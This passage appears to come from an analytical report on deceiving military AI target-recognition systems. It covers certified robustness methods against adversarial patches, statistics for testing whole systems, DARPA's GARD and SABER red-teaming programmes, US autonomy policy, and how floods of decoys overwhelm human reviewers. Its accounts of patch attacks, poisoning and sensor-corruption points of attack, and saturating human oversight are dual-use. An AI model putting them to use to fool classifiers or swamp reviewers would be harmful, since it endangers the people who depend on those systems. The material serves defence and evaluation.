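Waiting gives a different kind of independence, because the deceiver has to maintain the deception over time. A real tank cools after its engine stops, leaves tracks when it moves and needs fuel. Waiting also shows whether the trucks by the river cross. A defender can also provoke a reaction instead of waiting for one, as Maurin did with the false radio call that drew soldiers out of their bunker. A deceiver can move the dummies at night or turn down their heaters on schedule, but every hour of pretence adds work and another chance of a mistake.

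Daniel and colleagues observe that events eventually expose almost all deceptions. The deceiver only needs the false belief to last long enough to be useful, and for a decoy that may be only until the other side fires.

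## Mathematical guarantees of robustness

A second sensor or a second look makes deception harder, but it doesn't limit what an opponent can achieve. Testing doesn't either, because it covers only the attacks somebody thought to try, whereas a robustness certificate relies on a proof.

Each proof is about one input. Let g be the classifier, x an image, and A(x) a stated set of altered versions of x, for example every version with a square patch of up to 32 by 32 pixels. A certificate for x is a proof that

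g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in A(x).

A mathematical guarantee of robustness holds against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, and against attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as the altered image belongs to A(x), the set of altered versions of image x that the guarantee covers.

The true label doesn't appear in this formula, so a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is right. A program that answers "bush" to every image would get a certificate for every image and every set of alterations. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images that the classifier gets right and that also have a certificate. Most methods may fail to certify an image even if no attack on it exists, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack.

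### Randomised smoothing

In 2019, randomised smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. It turns any classifier into a more stable one:

1. Add random noise to every number in the image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation s.
2. Run the classifier on the noisy copy and record the label.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh noise.
4. Answer with the most common label.

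Suppose that the most common label would win a share pA of all possible noisy copies, and the runner-up a share pB. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer can't change as long as the size of the alteration is less than

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so it is 0 for 50% and about 2.33 for 99%.

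When brightness runs from 0 to 1 and s is 0.5, a vote of 99% for "truck" and 1% for "bush" gives an R of 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof works because altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and after a short shift the new cloud still overlaps most of the old one. Cohen and colleagues showed that the classifier that loses the most votes from a given shift has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to the shift. Even with that classifier, the leading label keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − size/s), where Φ turns a point on the curve back into a share. In the example, "truck" keeps at least 91% of the votes after an alteration of size 0.5 and 63% after one of size 1. At 1.16 its guaranteed share falls to 50%, and the proof no longer applies. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can derive a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

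A radius of 1.16 is very small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three of these numbers from 0 to 1, a change of size √3, or about 1.73, which is already outside the guarantee. Turning a black square of 32 by 32 pixels white is a change of about 55. If an attacker spreads a change of 1.16 evenly over the image, each number moves by 0.003, less than one brightness level out of 255. Smoothing of this kind therefore protects against faint changes to the whole image, which an enemy in the field can rarely make.

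The calculation is also slow, because engineers have to estimate the vote shares by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to find the leading label and another 100,000 to estimate its share. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, with at most a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. Using fewer copies reduces the certified radius. If s is 0.5 and 100 copies all get the same label, the true share could still be as low as 93% at that level of confidence, so the radius is only 0.75, compared with about 1.9 for 100,000 unanimous copies.

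A deployed system could take the vote without computing the certificate. With 100 copies this took 0.15 seconds, but the program gave no answer for 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker can also force the program to abstain by deliberately making the vote close.

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. To certify alterations of size 3, Cohen and colleagues had to use so much noise that ordinary accuracy fell to 44%. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reduced this problem by using a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. They did not have to retrain anything.

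Another approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant and needs no noise. A network has a Lipschitz constant of K if changing its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than K × d. Suppose K is 1, and a score above 0 means "truck" while one below 0 means "bush". If an image scores 0.3, no alteration smaller than 0.3 can change the answer, and a single run of the network is enough to prove it. Networks restricted in this way are hard to make accurate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built one with two billion parameters.

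| Method | Size of alteration covered | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 49% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1 | 37% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 3 | 12% |
| Smoothing with cleaned copies, Carlini and colleagues | 0.5 | 71% |
| No noise, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| No noise, Hu and colleagues | 1 | 22.4% |

The 71% is still close to the best result at that size. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) matched or slightly exceeded the certified accuracy of Carlini and colleagues on 250 photographs. The method of Hu and colleagues still trails smoothing on ImageNet, but its certificates have no risk of sampling error, and its results kept improving as the models grew.

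On CIFAR-10, making the network larger improved its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the data set, and they solved the problem by adding images generated by a diffusion model. That may be harder for radar images of an enemy's vehicles.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a formula and certifies images nearly ten times as fast. It also reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in a setting where the best earlier method it compares against reached 29.2%. However, the formula treats the network as linear near each image, which real networks are not. The guarantee seems only as good as that approximation, so the accuracy gain warrants some caution.

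### Covering up a patch

A defender who knew where an adversarial patch was could cover it up. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) shows how to do this without knowing where the patch is.

The defender first assumes a maximum patch size, then prepares a set of square masks so that at least one of them will completely cover a patch of that size anywhere in the image. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough. The procedure is called double masking:

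1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the result. If all 36 labels agree, output that label.
2. If they don't agree, take each mask that gave a minority label, leave it in place and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all of these labels match the minority label, output it.
3. If no minority label passes, output the majority label.

Suppose a patch on a truck makes the classifier label the truck "bush". Most masks miss the patch, so "bush" is the majority label. One mask covers the patch and gives "truck". With the patch hidden, adding any second mask still gives "truck", so the program outputs "truck". Another mask might cover half of the patch and give "car". But one of the second masks will cover the whole patch and give "truck", so the program rejects "car".

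To certify an image, engineers take a clean, labelled copy and try every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If the classifier is right every time, no patch of the assumed size can make the procedure fail. The proof considers the three ways in which a wrong label might win:

- It can't win unanimously in the first round, because one mask removes the patch and gives the right label.
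- It can't win as a minority label, because one of the second masks removes the patch and breaks the agreement.
- It can't win as the majority label, because the right label is then in the minority and passes its own check.

Double masking took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph in Xiang and colleagues' tests. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but reduced certified accuracy from 62% to 44%. The table compares double masking with a later method against patches of similar size.

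| Task and method | Patch, share of image | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, double masking | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, best earlier result cited by Lyu and colleagues | 2% | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| ImageNet, CertMask | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CertMask | 2.4% | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| Traffic signs, double masking | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| Traffic signs, double masking with special training | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

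*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has the highest figures. It uses a single round of masks, arranged so that a fixed number of them, such as six, cover any possible patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree, the program outputs the label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there isn't one. Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every patch the required number of times, but their four theorems do not cover the voting rule. Under the rule as described, if one more masked image got the right label despite the patch, that label would have seven votes, and the program would output the majority label, which could be wrong. The 64.9% is therefore a safer figure for what has been fully proved.

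*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that double masking fails on signs because a mask over the centre hides the digits. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 then look the same. When the researchers covered one of the four central positions, a small network mislabelled 50% to 59% of the signs, compared with about 3% when they covered the border. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the sample was certified.

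Military vehicles may have the same problem. Saxena and colleagues used masks 38 pixels wide on images of 128 by 128 pixels. A typical vehicle in the ATRNet-STAR radar images fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, so one such mask could hide about 70% of it.

Saxena and colleagues raised certified accuracy to 60% by training the network on signs with pairs of masks over them. They describe part of this training as "forcing reliance on peripheral cues", which could encourage shortcuts. A classifier that recognised vehicles by the ground around them, as Shaya's background-only networks did, would probably do well under masks and have many predictions certified, but it would fail once the vehicles moved to different ground. Saxena and colleagues did not test whether their network had learned a similar shortcut.

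In a test, an actual attack left the defended network 85.7% accurate. This is well above the certified 60%, partly because the attack was designed for the undefended network and partly because a certificate has to allow for the worst patch in the worst place.

Double masking also works for other shapes and for several patches, but certified accuracy falls. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Xiang and colleagues achieved certified accuracy of 63.2% against one square patch covering 2% of the image, but only 45.8% against two patches of 1% each. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extended the method to images with several labels, which are closer to a drone's view than images of one centred object.

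### The right answer or an alarm

Some certificates guarantee something weaker than a correct label. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified recovery, in which the program gives the same label for every attacked version of an image, from certified detection, in which it raises an alarm whenever an attack changes the label.

An alarm is easier to guarantee than a right answer, much as in Tramèr's theorem on detecting and classifying. The program raises the alarm if any single mask changes the label. The guarantee requires the classifier to be right only under each of the 36 single masks, rather than under all 666 combinations. Xiang and colleagues compared double masking with Minority Reports, an earlier alarm-based method. At an ordinary accuracy of about 84%, each certified around 60% of ImageNet photographs. Minority Reports could certify 74.3%, but with lower ordinary accuracy. *Toward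 Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends guaranteed alarms to some images that the classifier mislabels even without a patch.

The better choice depends on whether anyone can respond to an alarm. If an analyst has time to look at the image, an alarm may be enough, and it also reveals that something is wrong. A missile or a drone without a radio link has nobody to alert. Xiang and colleagues also point out that an attacker can make a system that relies on alarms raise one every time, so that it never gives an answer. Certified recovery avoids this and doesn't require the machine to recognise the deception, because the patch no longer changes the answer.

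### Images that may already contain a patch

Engineers calculate certified accuracy from clean images with known labels. Once a system is deployed, nobody knows the true label of an image or whether the image already contains a patch. Xiang and colleagues say explicitly that they do not aim to guarantee the answer for individual images in deployment.

The same check can be run on each new image by using the classifier's own answer in place of the true label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can't certify an image after a successful attack, even if the clean version had a certificate. The patch changes the classifier's answer for the unmasked image, but the mask that covers the patch restores the original answer, so the two answers differ and the check fails.

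MRCert uses up to four masks, enough to deal with the patch already there and one more that an attacker might add. It was tested on attacked versions of 500 ImageNet photographs. Where the patch had fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert gave the right label and a certificate for 35.1% of photographs with patches 16 pixels wide and 24.8% with patches 32 pixels wide. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

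Even this certificate only guarantees that the label matches the one the classifier would have given without the patch. If the classifier would mistake the truck for a bush without the patch, the program can certify "bush". An operator who takes the certificate as proof of a correct identification would then be misled.

### Certified robot actions

Guarantees are harder to obtain for robots. Their outputs are movements rather than labels, so two masked images will almost never produce exactly the same output. Each movement also changes the images the camera captures next, so a guarantee for one image provides little assurance about the whole task.

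*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts double masking to the vision-language-action models that control robots. It first measures how much masks change the robot's movements when there is no attack, and uses this to set a tolerance. During a task, the program looks for a mask for which adding any second mask changes the robot's movement by no more than the tolerance. If it finds one, the robot makes the movement computed with that first mask, and the decision is certified. A run is certified only if every decision in it is certified.

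In simulation, the best model completed 94% of its tasks with a full certificate while under patch attack, and another model, π0, completed about 62%. On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without an attack and four of ten with a patch in view. The defence raised the four successes to six, but only three of the six had a full certificate. Ten trials per condition are too few to say much about the true rates, although the gap between simulation and the real arm is large.

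The certificate proves that each movement is close to one the robot would have made with the patch covered, but not that the robot will complete the task. Lu and colleagues show that it guarantees success only if movements this close always lead to success, which is a separate assumption about the robot and its surroundings. A looser tolerance certifies more runs but guarantees less about each one.

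The method can also take a lot of computation. With 64 masks, which the team used in some of its tests, one decision could require more than 4,000 runs of the model, although the search stops as soon as it finds a suitable mask.

### What lies outside the guarantees

No certificate described here covers decoys. A camera pointed at an inflatable tank takes a clean picture of a real object, and if the classifier labels it "tank", a certificate protects that wrong label against small changes to the image. The same would be true of a Gerbera that a classifier mistakes for a Shahed. A larger radius or more masks would not help, because the image has not been altered.

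Repainting a whole truck is far too large a change for smoothing to certify. Masks can handle a repainted object if it is small enough in the image, and Lu and colleagues certified many simulated runs in which an attacker had changed an object's texture. But masking does not help a classifier that has to name the truck, because a mask large enough to cover all of the paint hides the whole truck.

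A patch may also be larger than the defender assumed. Masks designed for a patch 32 pixels wide leave part of a wider one visible in some positions, so the proof no longer holds. A deceiver doesn't need to print a bigger patch if the camera is moving closer. When a drone halves its distance to a truck, a patch that covered 2% of the image covers about 8%. Xiang and colleagues could certify only 46.1% of ImageNet photographs against patches of that size, and 20.5% against patches half as wide as the image.

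Certified accuracy also depends on the test images. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images, so a classifier that fails in unfamiliar places will have few useful certificates there. Shaya's network had an ordinary accuracy of 22.8% in new scenes, so no certification method could have given it a higher certified accuracy there.

### Why a narrow guarantee is still useful

Most published defences against adversarial examples have later been broken by better attacks. Certificates prevent this for the alterations they cover. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their ImageNet test photographs against alterations of size 0.5, and apart from a small allowance for sampling error, no later attack can reduce that figure. Xiang and colleagues did not have to design any attacks to evaluate PatchCleanser, because its certified accuracy already accounts for the strongest possible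 one.

An authority deciding whether to approve a system could therefore rely on such a figure without guessing how inventive the enemy will be, as long as the test images resemble what the system will see in operation.

Certificates also restrict what a deceiver can do. If a classifier has a certificate for most of the images it is likely to receive, small stickers will usually fail against it. The deceiver then has to use a larger patch, repaint the vehicle or build a decoy, all of which cost more. A large patch is also easier for a person to notice, though a good decoy may not be.

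## Testing and approving a whole system

A robustness certificate covers one classifier's answer to one image. Before an armed force uses a system, somebody has to decide whether the whole system is fit for use, including the sensors, software, operators and any weapon, a decision called system approval. In the Tempe crash, later stages of Uber's software mishandled the classifier's changing labels, which no certificate for the classifier would have covered. An approving authority therefore also needs field tests of the complete system against people who are trying to deceive it.

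### What 300 successful trials establish

Suppose a target-recognition system completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for p = 1% and lower for higher failure rates. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. After n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

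The trials have to be independent, which rules out counting 300 video frames from one flight as 300 trials. They also have to come from the same mix of situations as the system will meet in use, because the failure rate in this calculation is an average. If situation s makes up a share w_s of the mix, and the system fails in that situation with probability p_s, then

p = Σ w_s p_s.

A deceiver can make the same situation s come up every time, and the failure rate is then p_s. Since no term w_s p_s in the sum can be larger than the total p, p_s is at most p/w_s. If p is at most 1% and the situation makes up a tenth of the mix, the system fails in it at most 10% of the time. If the situation makes up only a hundredth, the limit is 100%, so the system could fail in it every time.

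The classifier that misreads a truck from one viewing angle in 1,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 300 random trials without a failure. More trials would eventually reveal that error, but they would not show whether a new kind of inflatable tank that the testers had not thought of could fool the classifier, because none of the trials would include one.

Testers can get closer to the real problem by using a red team, a group of people authorised to play the enemy. The result depends on who is in the team and what they have to work with. Suppose 20 independent teams each spend a month trying to fool the system, and all of them fail. Treating each team as one trial, the chance that another team of the same kind would succeed is at most about 14%, with 95% confidence. That limit doesn't apply to an enemy army, which may have years, a larger budget and a captured copy of the system. Once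 the army finds a trick that works, it can repeat it along the whole front.

Testing a system against a red team can produce a record of the deceptions tried, what the team knew, what each attempt cost, and what happened. A single deception that works repeatably proves that the system has a weakness, while a failed one shows only that this particular trick, at that cost, did not work. When RAND tested printed patches on a Jeep, the deception failed. That result would help an authority approve a high-flying surveillance aircraft but not a small attack drone.

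### GARD and its test tools

DARPA's first large programme on this problem was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD. According to DARPA's *GARD*, defences at the time tended to work only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged them by simple measures that might have little to do with security. The programme aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack and test them in realistic scenarios.

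It left behind four public tools, which DARPA (2021) describes:

- Armory is a virtual testbed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks, then vary the scenario to see whether the result holds.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences. It began outside GARD, and Armory draws heavily on it.
- APRICOT is a set of images for studying how well physical adversarial patches work against object detectors in real settings.
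- The Self-Study repository, from Google Research, holds "test dummies", which are defences already known to be broken. Researchers practise on them to learn how to find the faults in their own.

The last of these addresses the weak testing that Carlini and Wagner exposed in 2017. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, wanted the field to copy cryptography, where researchers publish their methods and let others try to break them. This is a good way to find weak defences, but it is harder for an armed force to do once a system is in service, because publishing the design would also help the enemy.

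In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said the agency had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which spreads AI through the department. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports this and his example of a sticker that could make software mistake a tank for a school bus. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing in 2025, because the programme was ending. Turek called the defences state of the art, but the article doesn't specify which ones the office received or whether any system in service uses them.

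### SABER moves the tests outdoors

A year later, DARPA's *SABER* stated that the risks to AI systems in service "remain largely unknown" because nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. Attacks might be much weaker in the field than in the laboratory, as they were for the Jeep and for most of the cars that Wang and colleagues tested. Or an opponent might combine several methods and do more harm than any single experiment suggests.

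DARPA started the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in March 2025. The programme is building a red team to attack existing ground vehicles and drones in the kind of setting where soldiers would use them. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control of the data and could see inside the model.

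The programme manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, thinks earlier work focused too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other places to attack, such as the surroundings, the sensors and the data links. His slides for prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), mark eight points of attack between the scene and the final output. A red team might plant misleading objects where the system gathers its training data, break into the database that stores it, corrupt a sensor's feed, or put a patch in the scene. Conventional hacking and jamming count only if they are used to make the AI go wrong.

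SABER has two nine-month exercises. In the first, a self-driving ground vehicle crosses rough terrain using sensors including cameras, lidar and radar, and the red team tries to slow it down. In the second, a drone with a camera and perhaps a heat sensor attempts a reconnaissance or strike mission. Each exercise has four rounds of experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9.

The rules make this a more realistic test than most published experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with four levels of access to the system, from full knowledge to almost none, and must deal with several sensors at once. The evaluation will also cover the red team's effect on a human supervisor's decisions and how easy its attacks are to notice. The tests will use small models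 of the kind a drone can carry and exclude large generative models.

Bastian's slides also give a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

R = 1/(θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, T is the time needed to prepare the attack, and C is the cost. T and C are scaled so they can be added to P, and the three weights θ add up to 1. A higher R means a better red team.

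Suppose the weights are equal and a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres per hour. A quick, inexpensive attack slows it to 8, so P is 0.4. If T is 0.2 and C is 0.3, the mean of the three values is 0.3 and R is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A second attack stops the vehicle, so P is 0, but it takes the maximum time and money on the scale, so T and C are both 1 and R is only 1.5. The score suits a team that wants to start with weaknesses that are quick and inexpensive to exploit, but it would be a poor basis for approval by itself. An enemy with plenty of time and money would prefer the second attack, so an authority would want to see effect, time and cost separately.

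The slides are also inconsistent in two places. They use 1/R as a proxy for security risk, but 1/R gets smaller as attacks get better. For the drone, they use the mission failure rate to measure performance under attack, but a successful attack would raise that rate and so lower the red team's score. The formula makes sense only if it uses the mission success rate instead.

The target is for the red team to score 20% above its first result by the third round and, ideally, 40% above it by the fourth. An improvement of that size would show that the red team was learning, and that stopping after the first round would have made the system look safer than it was. It wouldn't show how much more a better team could achieve. DARPA excludes work on improving the defences from the programme, though the red team will share what it learns with the systems' owners.

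DARPA was still bringing in contractors in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Neither announcement gives results from the exercises. The public may not see many, since taking part requires a security clearance and contractors need DARPA's permission to publish. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it will make it hard for outsiders to check any claim that a system withstood the red team.

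### What the rules require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service.

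The directive deals with deception in several places. The 2012 version already listed decoys and spoofing (false signals) among the causes of failure, as a notice by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, records. The 2023 wording is fairly demanding, but it leaves the hardest decisions to whoever plans the tests:

| Operative words | What they apply to | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
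| "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" | The conditions in which a weapon must work as expected | Which countermeasures are realistic, and how much the simulated enemy may know and spend |
| "sufficient confidence" | What testing and training must provide | Any number of trials or maximum failure rate |
| "resilient in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing" | The design of weapons that use AI | How strong the attacks should be |
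| "jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures or actions" | Causes of failure | How many resulting attacks on the wrong target are acceptable |
| "expected adversarial countermeasures" | A substantial change in these can require a new review | A deception that nobody expected and nobody has noticed |

The directive does not require a weapon to recognise deliberate deception. A weapon that cannot tell a decoy from a tank would still pass if it hit the right targets in tests that included no good decoys. The directive does require monitoring after a weapon enters service, and proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly.

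The directive's scope is also limited. The senior review does not cover weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, or supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against equipment used to attack them. Both kinds must still go through realistic testing. Unarmed drones and systems that are not weapons fall outside the directive, so a surveillance drone whose images lead a commander to order a strike may never face these requirements. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the testing.

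CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should extend its definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The directive would then cover some of the systems that depend most on perception, provided they could act without an operator.

The directive may soon change, if it hasn't already. The 2023 update was still the latest version in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In late July, Tan (2026) still called for an update in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

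The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this is very hard for a classifier trained on limited data to meet, as Shaya's tests on new scenes showed. But the memorandum doesn't specify the level of performance or mention decoys or camouflage. It gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and those might fill some of these gaps.

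Congress may put part of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting in June. The draft would make the existing review a legal requirement and set up a register of failures and near misses. It would also require the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon had asked that year to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Playing an inventive enemy takes skilled people and a lot of time on a test range, so the cut would make this requirement much harder to meet.

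Test procedures are less developed than policy. Bastian's slides compare AI security with cybersecurity, for which the Pentagon's guidebook sets out six phases, from understanding the requirements to a full mock attack. For AI security in March 2025, the slides show only three early steps and no red-team phases. According to the slides, the department also had no test ground for such work and no proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. NIST's taxonomy of attacks gives testers terms to describe what they tried, but it doesn't set a standard that a system can pass or fail.

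### Whether anyone can approve such a system

One could argue from the statistics that no authority should approve a weapon that relies on a learned classifier. Tests can't establish a limit on what an inventive opponent will achieve, and an error may be lethal.

That argument alone would also rule out armour, radios and human sentries, which armies approve even though no test can establish the limits of an opponent's inventiveness against them. A classifier is different because every copy has the same weakness. A trick that fools one drone will probably fool every drone with the same software, on the same day, whereas a trick that fools one sentry may not fool the next.

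The usual answer is to approve the system for a narrow, stated use and test it again when something changes. Narrowing the use gives stronger evidence from the same number of trials. If 300 trials have to cover 30 kinds of situation, there are ten trials for each, and ten successes leave a possible failure rate of up to 26%. If the approved use includes only three kinds, there are 100 trials for each, and 100 successes lower that limit to 3%. But an approval for daylight use in the desert restricts only the commander who switches the system on, and the enemy still decides what to place there.

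A narrow use is more valuable for limiting the harm. Suppose a ship's gun may fire only at fast objects approaching over open sea. Decoys can make it waste ammunition, which could be serious in a long attack, but they can't easily make it fire on a town. The directive requires weapons to keep their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or request the operator's input. Such limits can hold even when the classifier is completely wrong, as long as they work independently of it. However, an enemy can attack the other equipment they rely on. For example, a weapon that receives a false satellite-navigation signal may not detect that it has left its area.

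The harm that a review should allow for also depends on what the deceiver wants. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter to the defence secretary that adversaries might manipulate "hastily fielded systems" so that they hit friendly troops or civilians. Allied governments might then restrict or end US access to bases on their territory. An opponent with that aim could succeed without protecting any of its own tanks. Gallego asks how the Pentagon will prevent these incidents if it speeds up its reviews, but he does not argue that such weapons are impossible to approve.

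*Defining Autonomy* argues for moving faster. As CSIS puts it, "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia already uses autonomous systems in Ukraine and learns from each engagement. The paper proposes starting experiments now on US training ranges and analysing where the system failed after each mission. This fits most of what Gallego asks for, and a red team could use the same exercises. But the exercises would include only deceptions that the home side can imagine, while Russia's experience includes some devised by a real enemy.

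Approval therefore seems defensible where the authority has assumed that the classifier will sometimes be fooled, has worked out the worst that could follow, and can accept it. Approval is much harder to defend if the whole case for safety is a low failure rate in testing. Re-testing strengthens the first kind of approval, but nobody will order a new test until someone notices that the enemy has changed its methods. A register of near misses would help with decoys, because a missile that hits a balloon leaves evidence, but it would help less with concealment, since a tank that the system never reported won't be recorded.

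## Why speed in combat makes deception harder to catch

The fifth step of the argument is that combat leaves too little time for outside checks to make up for a classifier's weaknesses. A classifier labels an image in a fraction of a second, but a person needs seconds or minutes to review the label, and engineers need days or weeks to repair a system that an enemy has learned to fool.

### Three clocks

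The classifier rarely causes delays. The Chinese network for recognising stealth fighters took 1.5 milliseconds per image, and most of the automatic checks described so far add little to that, although some robustness certificates take minutes.

Human review is slower, and armed forces have been shortening it. Bloomberg reported that the Maven system cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes in the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Responsible Statecraft, citing +972 Magazine, describes approvals that took a few seconds and amounted to rubber-stamping.

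For repairs, Zhang and colleagues allow days to weeks to develop a software patch or a new tactic, hours to deploy new software, and weeks to retrain people. None of this can start until somebody notices the deception, for example through a statistical alert or a spot check of the system's output.

Random spot checks can take weeks to uncover a new form of deception. Suppose a drone force collects 10,000 images a day, and ten of them show vehicles hidden by a new trick. Analysts recheck 50 random images a day and always recognise a hidden vehicle. Each day they have about a 5% chance of drawing one of the ten, so they will need about 20 days on average. They have a one in 20 chance of needing more than 60. If the enemy's offensive lasts only a week, it will probably end before they discover the trick.

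Zhang and colleagues draw a lesson from electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. Success depended on how quickly a side recognised that the enemy had beaten a device, withdrew it and issued a replacement.

### Too many alerts

Human review can fail even when a deception detector works well. Suppose a system reports 1,000 contacts, of which 900 are real military objects and 100 are decoys. If a deception detector catches 80% of the decoys and wrongly flags 5% of the real objects, it raises 125 alerts, 80 correct and 45 false, and misses 20 decoys.

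At two minutes per alert, one reviewer needs more than four hours to check all 125 alerts. If the commander has to decide in half an hour, the reviewer gets through 15. The commander then needs a rule for the other 110, which will include about 70 decoys and 40 real weapons. Treating them all as decoys lets about 40 real weapons through, while treating them all as real means firing at about 70 decoys, plus the 20 decoys that were never flagged.

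The enemy can make this much worse by adding decoys, without making any of them more convincing:

| Decoys among 900 real objects | Alerts | Time for one reviewer | Share of alerts checked in half an hour | Decoys that pass unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 12% | 20 |
| 500 | 445 | 14 hours 50 minutes | 3% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 845 | 28 hours 10 minutes | 2% | 200 |

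Each extra decoy adds 1.6 minutes of work on average. One reviewer clears 30 alerts an hour, so about 38 new decoys an hour would fully occupy that person, and any more would make the queue grow. A better deception detector would lengthen the queue. If it caught 95% of 1,000 decoys, only 50 would pass unflagged, but the reviewer would face 995 alerts instead of 845.

More reviewers would help. Clearing 125 alerts in half an hour takes nine people, and clearing 845 takes 57. Decoys can cost far less than the weapons they imitate, so the enemy may be able to add decoys faster than the defender can train reviewers.

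Reviewers can also start with the contacts closest to a power station, or check one balloon and apply the answer to 30 others that look the same. The enemy can respond by varying the balloons. Zhang and colleagues did not test decoys, so the size of the effect in a real headquarters is unknown.

### Are people a sound fallback?

So far the example has assumed that a person who spends two minutes on an alert judges it correctly. Several experiments give reason to doubt this, though none closely reproduces a military headquarters.

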